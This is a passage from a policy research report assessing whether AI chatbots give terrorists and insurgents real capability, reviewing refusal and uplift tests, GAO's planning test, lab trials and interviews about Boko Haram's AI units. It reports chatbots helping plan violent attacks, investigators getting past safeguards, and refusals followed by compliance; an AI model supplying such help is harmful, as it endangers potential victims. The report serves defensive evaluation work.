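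The steps are not really independent, however. If the weak group practises until its skill rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but the practice lowers its chance of staying undetected from 0.5 to 0.3, the product of these two steps falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The group is then less likely to succeed, despite its greater skill. With these numbers, practice helps only if the chance of staying undetected remains above one in three.

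Reading about a subject is usually less conspicuous than practising it. Using a commercial chatbot may also expose a group, but in this example that risk would cancel out the gain from better knowledge only if the chance of staying undetected fell below 0.17.

Other connections between the steps work in a group's favour, because strengths tend to occur together. A veteran officer, for example, may bring knowledge, skill and discipline. If groups complete each of two steps half the time on average, and the steps are independent, a group completes both 25% of the time. But if half the groups have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have 10%, the average is 41%, nearly all of it from the strong groups. Weaknesses occur together too. Ouagrham-Gormley found that problems such as secrecy, fear and poor management did more damage in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

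A group may also get to repeat a step. If each try has a 40% chance of success, three independent tries give a 78% chance of at least one success, but only if the earlier failures don't kill anyone or attract attention. Simply multiplying the chances of each step therefore probably overstates the chances of a secret cell, because practice is dangerous for it, and understates those of an insurgency with experienced members and territory where it can try again.

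### Efficiency and new capability

In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin apply a different theory to the same question. They draw on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the things an environment lets a particular creature do. A tree, for example, may offer an animal food, an escape or a view. Similarly, what a technology offers terrorists depends on who they are and what they need, as well as on its design. A tool can also have a false affordance, a use it seems to offer but doesn't. An example would be a chatbot's confident answer to a question it can't really answer.

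Glazzard and colleagues reduce 19 criteria from two earlier frameworks to three: what a technology can do, how easily terrorists can get it, and what effect it achieves. They admit that nobody has properly tested either framework. Generative AI does well on availability, although only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique, which both face serious terrorist threats, used the internet in 2025. It also speeds up propaganda and research, but planners could already do much of that research from a laptop, so they gain efficiency rather than new abilities. Glazzard and colleagues consider claims about wholly new methods of attack speculative, because terrorists rarely experiment at the frontier of knowledge and usually find new uses for ordinary things.

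They also think alarm about AI-enabled terrorism takes money and attention away from other threats, and that earlier warnings turned out to be poor predictions. American and British leaders once feared terrorist cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, while actual terrorists increasingly used knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. This record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but AI is improving so rapidly that the past is a poor guide to its effects in two years.

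The conclusion in CTC Sentinel also rests on thin evidence. In a systematic review of 28 studies on terrorism and AI, only one study dealt with what terrorists gain from better access to information, and only in passing. With so little research on the question, a finding of "limited evidence" of greater capability is not surprising. Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members are a possible counterexample.

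Efficiency and capability are also harder to separate than the article implies, particularly in a war. Suppose an army changes its radio procedures every ten days and an insurgency needs thirty days to adapt, so it always adapts too late. If AI cuts that time to five days, the insurgency can use what it has learned for half of each period. AI has only saved time, but the insurgency can now do something it couldn't do before. By contrast, producing propaganda leaflets faster usually just results in more leaflets.

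CSIS took a similar view in July 2026, when it expected the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It quotes the May article on speculative scenarios, so the two are not entirely independent. CSIS expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, rather than build advanced systems of their own. It also notes that small improvements matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

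Small improvements can still add up to a large change. In the five-step example, improving every step by a tenth of its value raises the chance of success from 1.8% to 2.9%, an increase of 61%. Three such rounds would bring it to about 7.5%, nearly as much as the large jumps in knowledge and skill together. It is less clear whether AI can improve steps such as secrecy and coordination at all, and the history of weapons programmes gives little reason to expect that information alone would.

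### Can AI make practice easier?

The doubters' best historical evidence comes from the hardest tasks, such as copying a fighter engine. A state that can't do that may still be able to repair a truck, and most of what an insurgency wants to learn is closer in difficulty to truck repair. Kenney studied more ordinary skills, but before anyone could ask AI for advice. So the evidence doesn't settle how much AI can help with tasks that are too difficult for an untrained person but don't need a laboratory or an industry.

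Supporters of the erosion argument reply that AI can coach people through practice as well as give them information. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that models compress years of academic and practical experience into hours of conversation and can diagnose and troubleshoot problems. The claim of compression is more plausible for academic knowledge than for practical experience. Conversation can't give a person manual skill, but a good diagnosis can help them learn more from each failed attempt. The Washington Examiner reports that Boko Haram's members used AI as an "operational assistant" for troubleshooting. Controlled trials with novices can test how much such coaching helps.

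If coaching works, it might also ease the conflict between secrecy and practice. Suppose a learner normally needs 20 practice sessions, each with a 3% chance that somebody notices. The chance of finishing unnoticed is then 54%. If better feedback cuts the number of sessions to eight, the chance rises to 78%, with no loss of skill. This challenges Kenney's argument more seriously than AI knowing more than a manual does, because it concerns how much practice and risk it takes to acquire mētis. But coaching only helps in this way if the learner can describe each failure accurately.

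AI could also reduce the number of specialists a group needs. CSIS regards this as one of AI's main benefits to terrorists, since it lets less-trained people do work that once required experts, and small groups do work that once required large ones. Each specialist a group doesn't have to recruit is one fewer person who might refuse, quarrel with the leaders or talk to the police. This applies mainly to work that AI can finish by itself, such as translation.

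Simple attacks, such as those with a knife or a vehicle, need little training. A lack of practical skill was therefore never much protection against them, and AI can do little to help the attacker. If an attacker already has a 0.95 chance of knowing enough, perfect knowledge would raise the overall chance of success by only about a twentieth.

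## What do tests of AI assistance measure?

Trials can show whether AI coaching makes up for a lack of practice, but most published tests of AI and violence measure something easier. They establish one of four things, listed here from furthest from a capability to closest:

1. whether a model answers a harmful request
2. whether the answer is more useful than what a search would find
3. whether experts think a plan made with AI could work
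4. whether people with AI do a task better than similar people without it

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model may answer a question but give nonsense, and people with a workable plan may be unable to carry it out. None of the best-known tests has a group face an opponent who resists, though a military capability must work against one.

### Whether a model answers

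In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios. According to ASIS, their prompts hinted at the user's motives, for example through racist language. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most of their responses. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses.

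These figures measure how well safeguards work. A high rate of help shows that a chatbot failed to detect signs that a user was dangerous, or helped despite them, but not that the user learned anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, presents a larger test, with 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

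The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or getting firearms. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, adds in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with agents, and autonomous operations. An insurgency probably spends more time on planning and security than on the subjects that models refuse most reliably.

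Compliance varied from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the tester gave, even though the technical content was the same. A refusal rate therefore partly reflects how the testers wrote their prompts, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Each model received about 92 prompts on average, across 26 kinds of misuse. That is enough for an overall average, but three or four prompts per kind are too few to rank models on any one kind of misuse.

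### Whether the answer is useful

Tech Against Terrorism also tried to measure how much the answers added to what a web search would find. Hadley explains that for each prompt the team had an AI agent run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer against it. Around a third of responses gave usable uplift by this standard. If the full refusals gave no uplift, about three-quarters of the remaining responses provided it (0.33 / 0.43 ≈ 0.77).

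Two of the 27 models were modified versions with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving these two out would lower the share of responses that weren't full refusals only from 43% to about 39%.

The search baseline makes this test much more informative than a refusal rate. But the test only compares two texts and doesn't measure what an actor could achieve with them. Hadley describes checking accuracy only for explosives and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, so the grading may also be too generous on ordinary military subjects. For example, a fluent supply plan with the wrong fuel figures might have counted as useful.

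Hadley considers every figure a lower bound because the testers asked only single questions, in English, about 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse. That is reasonable for how much models will reveal, since a persistent user can probably get more, but the figures aren't necessarily a lower bound on what a person could do with the answers.

Swiss public institutions got the opposite result when they tested Apertus 1.5, their pair of open models, on specialised military knowledge before release. The tests, under the heading "Dual Use and Insurgency", covered five languages and included versions with the safety training removed, so that refusals couldn't hide the models' knowledge. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the original models nor the versions without safety training gave any useful information in the cases analysed.

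Their separate test on indiscriminate weapons shows why compliance and usefulness need separate scores. The versions without safety training gave realistic-looking answers, but the testers judged these answers insufficient to act on and no better than what was already on the web. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded them as dangerous.

The insurgency result may reflect the limits of Apertus more than the limits of AI in general. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many. Xu and colleagues were also judging their own product, and they report the result in one sentence, without giving the number of questions or saying what counted as "useful".

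In the weapons test, models refused less often in Serbian, chosen as a language with relatively little training text. Many insurgents speak languages with far less, so a benchmark in English could overestimate how often models would refuse them. The models' answers in those languages might also be worse, though.

### Whether experts find a plan feasible

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested whether AI platforms could produce complete attack plans. It released its findings on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators used two of the platforms ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform produced a plan that GAO judged feasible in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards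 on every platform, but the investigators overcame them.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and ran the test once on each. It checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. This makes the result stronger than a grade on a single answer, because someone with relevant experience considered whether the information was right. But nobody carried out any part of an attack, so the test couldn't measure how often such a plan would succeed.

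GAO said the information was not new but that AI saved time, with plans ready in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO timed the work with AI but had no control group planning the same attacks without it, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The people using the chatbots were investigators, not novices, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the user's experience. All four attempts succeeded, but if the true success rate were 47%, four successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

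How much the saved time matters depends on who saves it. A quick plan might keep a person acting alone from giving up after a week of confusing reading. But suppose an organised group needs six months to recruit, raise money and practise, plus six weeks to plan. Cutting the planning to a day shortens the whole effort by about a fifth. GAO's scenarios also involved civilian targets, which don't manoeuvre or shoot back, so the scenarios are better evidence about harm than about the knowledge gap with an army.

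Other planning exercises did have control groups. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 exercise on biological threats that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with the web alone or with the web and a language model. It found no significant difference (p = 0.64). A trial by Anthropic that year with 30 experts also found none. In 2025, however, Anthropic reported that people using its Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well as the comparison group, and those using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well. These studies were small and had different designs, but they suggest that models became more helpful with written plans between 2024 and 2025. GAO tested even newer models.

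### Whether people do better with AI

The largest gains come from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

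The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. The novices evidently failed to get the best answers out of the models, or made good answers worse.

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. All participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant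 was in.

Active Site's main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference,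 though it is better evidence against an enormous effect.

The other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysts chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. AI probably gave a modest benefit, mostly by helping people get started and get further.

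The participants' own accounts help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for manual skills that a beginner has to see. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the one task where Active Site could check this. When participants had to choose materials, those with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right materials.

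Active Site's highest plausible figure for a typical task, 2.62, is just below the lowest plausible figure in Zhang and colleagues, 2.63. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Active Site measured whether people finished practical tasks, while Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately people answered questions. But both studied novices in biology, used models from about the same period, and compared them with the internet alone. The contrast supports the older argument from Kenney and others that knowing the answer is often the easier part of a skill.

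How well either study applies to military work depends on the skill. Adapting a program or translating a manual is like the computer tasks, while repairing a generator is more like the laboratory trial. For repairs, the best available starting estimate is probably that mid-2025 models provide a modest gain.

An insurgency with experienced mechanics could gain more than these novices did, because the mechanics are better at recognising a bad answer. Models have also improved greatly since August 2025. At the rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks they can complete would have grown roughly eighteenfold between then and November 2026. Progress on software doesn't necessarily make a beginner better at manual work, but it should mean fewer wrong answers.

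An armed group has a harder task in other ways. Active Site gave participants the equipment, the materials and a place where they could fail safely, and it paid them by the hour to attend. The trial tested separate steps, each done by one person, so it provides no evidence about coordination between people. Hezbollah's failures in 2006 were mostly failures of coordination.

### A safe test of military uplift

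Researchers could study coordination without involving weapons. Much of staff work is moving people and supplies while someone interferes, and a disaster relief exercise requires the same skills. Teams of six would spend several weeks supplying villages after a flood, on a computer map or with real vans on a closed site. An opposing player who didn't know which teams had AI would close roads and disrupt radio messages within fixed rules. The main score would be the share of deliveries that arrived on time.

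The organisers would assign teams at random to one of three kinds of help:

- a search engine and manuals
- the same sources and an AI model
- the same sources and an experienced human planner

The human planner stands in for the veteran whom an insurgency might ask, a comparison that most existing trials leave out.

A score based on many deliveries would also avoid the problem that weakened Active Site's trial, where nearly everyone failed a single yes-or-no test. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

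teams per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations of the teams' scores. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the study would need 64 teams per group, or 1,152 people in all. That would be expensive with real vans but manageable on a computer map. A small pilot could set the difficulty so that teams without AI succeed about half the time.

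To measure the knowledge gap as well as uplift, the organisers would run the same exercise with trained staff officers, some with AI and some without, and compare the officers' gain from AI with the novices'. Comparing two gains takes about twice as many teams per group as measuring one, because each gain has its own uncertainty. Teams of experienced civilian planners would also help, because a veteran insurgent is more like them than like a student volunteer.

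Near the end, the organisers could take the AI away for a round to see whether people had learned from it or only relied on it. They could then replace two members of each team to test whether the team had built up organisational knowledge.

An outside board should review the design and results before publication, as Active Site's advisory board did for its trial. No exercise can reproduce fear or casualties, so every group would probably score better than it would in a war, and the novices' scores might be inflated more than the officers'.

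## What did AI change for an organised insurgency?

An exercise can control who gets AI, but it leaves out fear, casualties and an enemy who is trying to win. In Antonia Juelich's interviews, former members of Boko Haram described a real war against an army, but nobody had controlled who used AI and nobody had recorded the results.

Juelich, a specialist in terrorism and technology, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* on 10 July 2026 through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich met 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria and held 57 interviews with them in all. They came from both factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's network, and its rival JAS. Former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok,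 Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Juelich dates the study's interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. It probably mistook the dates of the events described for the dates of the interviews, since Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), a Greek news report, says the testimony mostly concerns 2023 and 2024.

### Trainers, units and a chain of questions

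Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives travelled to ISWAP's camps and held repeated training sessions on how to use AI. According to HSToday, one session had roughly 30 to 50 participants, both leaders and chosen fighters, from different parts of ISWAP's territory. Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, quotes a former commander as saying the visitors "used a projector to show how it works on a big screen". The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and later helped with problems. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts.

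Some of the pupils knew almost nothing about AI before their training. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) mentions a former commander who had never seen OpenAI's logo before a workshop in 2023 or 2024.

Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. ASIS says the units had five to 20 people, though a former JAS commander described one of 23 working in a solar-powered room. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers and weapons specialists. The units trained commanders and managed paid subscriptions to several chatbots, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

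Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or to the AI unit, whose members asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. Leaders restricted access so they could keep oversight, which makes sense for a group that fears informers and leaks.

But the restriction also removes part of a chatbot's advantage over a manual, because the person typing is often not the person with the problem. If a fighter's question goes through a commander to the unit, and the answer comes back the same way, it takes four handovers. If each handover preserves the meaning 90% of the time, the meaning survives the whole exchange only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Any follow-up question from the chatbot has to go back through the same people. Some technical specialists reportedly avoided this by working with a laptop beside them.

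Before operations, the factions asked AI to identify captured equipment, find faults in weapons, and help with explosive devices, tactics and logistics. During operations, they asked it how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong.

### Is an AI unit a staff?

The arrangement resembles parts of a military staff and a lessons-learned office. It gives specialists a permanent role, provides a route for questions, and keeps some knowledge in the group if a member dies, so it counts as organisational knowledge even though the answers come from a commercial product.

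| | Battalion staff | Boko Haram's AI units |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Turn the commander's aim into one plan for all units | Answer questions and advise commanders |
| Members | Officers who learned the same routine at the army's schools | Trusted specialists, some with training from foreign visitors |
| Sources | Doctrine, intelligence reports, reports from units | Chatbots, members' experience, what fighters report |
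| Testing a plan | Staff criticism, exercises against a practised opponent | Specialists' judgement, some rehearsal, battle |
| Outside dependence | Its own government's budget and supply | AI companies, and Islamic State contacts for subscriptions and advice |

An AI unit differs most from a military staff in the staff's main task, which is to notice problems nobody has asked about and get others to act on them. If fuel trucks can't use a bridge, for example, the staff has to notice and then get four other sections to change their plans. An AI unit that waits for questions will miss a problem that no commander has noticed. It could ask a chatbot to look for gaps in a plan, but someone would still have to make the different commanders adjust.

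This way of using AI suits a group that already has a large membership, a chain of command and territory it controls. A commander with forty fighters could not spare 23 people to work on laptops.

### The trench

Fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base but could not get past the defensive trench around it. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* dates the attack to a couple of years before July 2026 and reports that the group asked AI for help before trying again. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* adds that mechanics worked on the problem and the fighters practised before the next attempt. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, a commentator's retelling, says they rehearsed on practice trenches and then took the base.

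AI supplied ideas for crossing the trench. The group already had almost everything else it needed, including motorcycles, mechanics, riders willing to risk a fall, and somewhere to dig a trench and practise without the army interrupting. It also knew from the failed assault exactly what the obstacle was, so it could ask a clear question. A small cell in a city could have received the same answer but been unable to use it.

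How much the ideas helped depends on what the group would have done without AI, which is hard to know. People jump motorcycles for sport, and videos of it are easy to find. An experienced mechanic might have had a similar idea, or the group might have found a way by experimenting, though with more injuries and over a longer time. The most likely benefit is therefore that AI made the group faster or more confident. That may still have mattered if it let the group attack before the army improved its defences.

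The outcome of an assault also depends on the garrison. Armies teach that a trench is useful mainly if defenders watch it and can fire on anyone trying to cross. If the second assault succeeded, it might have been because the riders crossed well, because the garrison defended poorly, or both. An army can also dig a wider trench after losing one base, so this kind of advantage may not last long.

### Twenty fighters instead of 200

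The other episode concerns judgement more than equipment. According to HSToday, a former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 people and lost 60. The fighter said AI helped the group learn that "it sometimes makes sense to only send 20" and learn more about coordinating smaller units.

This lesson is more central to military knowledge than the trench is, because it concerns how a group uses its people. An army's observers might have drawn it from the attack in an afternoon, but ISWAP had no such observers, and a chatbot trained on a great deal of military writing could plausibly fill some of that gap.

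However, the most important information, that 60 people were dead, came from the battle. Any commander who loses 30% of an attacking force has reason to consider sending fewer people. The group also had to supply leaders who could make decisions without a senior commander beside them, because small units depend on such leaders. ISWAP had been fighting for years and probably had many of them. An inexperienced militia that split into groups of 20 on a chatbot's advice might lose those groups one at a time.

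A chatbot may also have made it easier for subordinates to question a plan, although this is speculation. Where it is dangerous to tell a leader that an attack was badly planned, they could instead report that the AI recommended a smaller force. The advice would then be useful even if many of them already agreed with it.

Survivors may also remember the change as more successful than it was. Suppose the group loses 25 fighters in an average attack, with large variations, and changes its methods only after a disaster in which it loses 60. Even if the change did nothing, losses in the next attack would average about 25, and survivors would remember them falling by more than half. In this case, losses would also be lower simply because the attacks were smaller, since a force of 20 can't lose 60 people. Judging whether the smaller attacks were better would require knowing how often they achieved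 their aims, compared with larger attacks on similar targets.

### How far to trust the testimony

According to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and needed that time to build enough trust for people to talk. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, an average of about two each, and so could return to a subject and see whether the story changed. But repeat interviews with the same person are not independent evidence, and some of the 27 may have heard the same stories in the same camp.

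The interviewees were also far from a random sample. According to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Choosing such people was sensible, since ordinary fighters would have seen little of the AI units, but the sample is no use for estimating how common AI use was across the movement. All of the interviewees had also left the movement, and a defector might exaggerate AI's role to seem important or to please a researcher interested in it, or might play down their own part in something violent.

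The agreement between former members of ISWAP and JAS is more reassuring, because the two factions are enemies and reportedly got their training from different contacts. Former members of both described dedicated units and similar uses of AI. France 24 also quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, as saying the interviews supported early findings from Klein's own research.

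Interviewees are unlikely to be wrong about whether a room with laptops existed, and a weapons specialist who followed a chatbot's answer knows whether the jammed gun worked again. It is much harder to know whether AI improved tactics over a year of fighting. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." This shows satisfaction, but chatbots also give wrong answers. Enikos cautions that the accounts do not establish that every answer was accurate or that every attempt worked.

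A Google spokesman told the New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in this conclusion, and even if it is right about Gemini, the finding may not apply to the other five chatbots the group used. A vague answer might also be enough for an engineer who already knows most of the subject.

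The study gives no estimate of how much more capable AI made Boko Haram, and it doesn't argue that any attack would have been out of reach without it. One sentence, as quoted by ASIS, seems to go further, saying that several improvements together enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". There is no contradiction if this means only that the improvements depended on one another. Readers should still be careful not to infer that the group could not have managed without AI, which is a much stronger claim than that no single improvement was enough.

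The evidence is also getting old. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but Chow reports use as recently as mid-2025, so either a few left later or some of the most recent information is second-hand. Nearly all the use they describe therefore involved models much weaker than those of late 2026. AI companies say their safeguards have improved, and the study did not test whether the group's ways of getting round refusals would still work. Better answers could make an AI unit more useful today and stricter refusals could make it less useful, but the study can't show which effect would be larger.

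### Did the insurgents fight better?

If AI had made a large difference, it might show in the course of the war. Samuel describes a potential resurgence of Boko Haram, particularly ISWAP, after a period of relative decline, with more than 300 incidents in northeast Nigeria and the Lake Chad Basin in the first part of 2025. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports more than 200 ISWAP attacks, with at least 500 deaths, since an offensive began at the start of 2025. It also reports that JAS is increasingly able to attack military posts.

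Training began in about 2023, most of the reported use was in 2024, and the factions became more dangerous in 2025. This timing is consistent with AI having helped them, but several other things changed in the same period or could explain the same successes.

ISS emphasises the factions' espionage. They generally gather information before they attack, and knowing when a garrison is weak may help them more than any tactical advice. A chatbot can help sort this information, but it cannot find out remotely how many soldiers are asleep at a particular base.

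ISWAP also acquired new weapons. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* reports that the group sent four drones carrying grenades against a base in Borno, having previously used drones only for surveillance. ActsSocial is a weak source and the attack was only an attempt, but armed drones could change a battle even if nobody in the group had used a chatbot. Some former members told Juelich that AI had helped them improve drones, so the two explanations, AI and new weapons, partly overlap.

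The foreign trainers are the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI, because they taught the leaders to use it. They may also have talked about tactics, drones or how other Islamic State affiliates had attacked similar bases. ISWAP put 30 to 50 leaders in one room, where they could compare experiences, which is what an army's lessons-learned programme tries to arrange. The leaders might have learned something useful that week even without the AI instruction.

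Finally, an insurgency can win more battles because its opponent is doing worse. A tired, undermanned garrison is easier to overrun even if the attackers have learned nothing new. Samuel's subtitle refers to the limits of Nigeria's military response.

A researcher with the right data could learn more by comparing areas than by comparing dates alone. ISWAP trained its commanders over about two years and restricted access, so some areas presumably had AI advice before others. If attacks improved first where commanders had been trained, and only later elsewhere, the case for AI or its trainers would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since the leadership probably chose its ablest commanders first. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who spoke to the Washington Examiner, suggests also using the suspicious activity that AI companies can see and the secret reports that intelligence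 agencies hold. Combining these with interviews could reveal more than any one of them.

### Why earlier researchers saw mostly propaganda

Before Juelich's study, most specialists thought that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging and not very sophisticated. Two months before the study came out, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a Combating Terrorism Center paper by Glazzard and colleagues, reported limited evidence of greater operational capability.

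Those researchers relied largely on what groups left online, and propaganda is the one product a group wants outsiders to see. If a group asks AI 900 questions about operations and 100 about propaganda, and outsiders find traces of 1% of the first and 80% of the second, they will see nine operational uses and 80 propaganda uses. They will conclude that about 90% of the group's AI use is propaganda, when the true figure is 10%. Juelich's interviews have the opposite bias because they concentrated on people likely to know about operations.

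The study is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that jihadists used AI only for propaganda than against the claim that AI has had limited effects. It also weakens the idea that jihadists are always slow to adopt technology. ISWAP's training began within about a year of ChatGPT's release, while al-Qaeda took far longer to move to social media. But one fast group with a helpful parent organisation doesn't show that jihadists in general adopt technology quickly.

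Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the two in a paper for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They discuss the limits of what they call the "pandemonium narrative" on Islamic State and AI, but they also call AI a novel and dangerous tool for jihadists. Juelich's findings are consistent with this position. Former members describe a group that adopted AI eagerly and used it for repairs, planning and reviews, while its weapons remained conventional. Some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but according to ADF Magazine neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones.

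### Beyond Boko Haram

Juelich's report argues that other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar training, because the organisation shares technical skills across its network. This is a reasonable inference from how ISWAP got its training, but there is much less direct evidence about other groups.

Some of the evidence shows encouragement to use AI more than actual use. Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI* describes a publication in which an Islamic State affiliate told recruits to use AI and ranked several Western and Chinese models. Avi Jager, of the AI security firm Alice, sees the publication as a shift from earlier jihadist scepticism about advanced technology to acceptance under tightly defined conditions. The Dominican Republic Post reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism got into an online forum where Islamic State supporters advised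 one another on using AI. These supporters may never have fought, so their advice is weak evidence of what an organised unit can do.

In February 2026 United Nations officials told the Security Council that Islamic State and its affiliates were making more use of advanced AI. DW also includes JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, among the extremist groups increasingly using AI, citing researchers who study its drones. Both reports are consistent with Juelich's account but give far less detail about who asked the questions, who answered them and what the group then did.

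Not every organised group would gain as much from AI as ISWAP may have. The Houthis control much of Yemen and have long received weapons and training from Iran. They can ask an Iranian adviser about a missile fault, so the uplift from a chatbot on that task may be small or even negative, though it could still help with translation, software and the many routine questions that advisers have no time for. An affiliate with no sponsor and no safe territory has more to learn from a chatbot, but it would struggle to gather 50 leaders for a lesson or give its riders a trench to practise on.

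## What has AI changed for lone attackers and small cells?

Boko Haram's AI units could draw on camps, mechanics and experienced fighters. A lone attacker has none of these, but needs only one success against people who aren't expecting an attack, so even a little help from AI could matter.

Lone attackers are the main terrorist threat in Western countries. Fox News cites the Global Terrorism Index's finding that they carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West. Hall (2026) reports in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the West had 52 lone-actor attacks in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Few of these attackers are entirely alone. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* gives the example of the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. No organisation commanded him, but he belonged to an online extremist world with its own manifestos and memes.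 An attacker can get motives and examples from such a world, but nobody there can watch them practise.

### Three attacks in 2025

On 1 January 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck to the entrance of the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, where it exploded. He shot himself, and six other people were injured. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy materials and how to get a phone anonymously. The local sheriff called this a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings.

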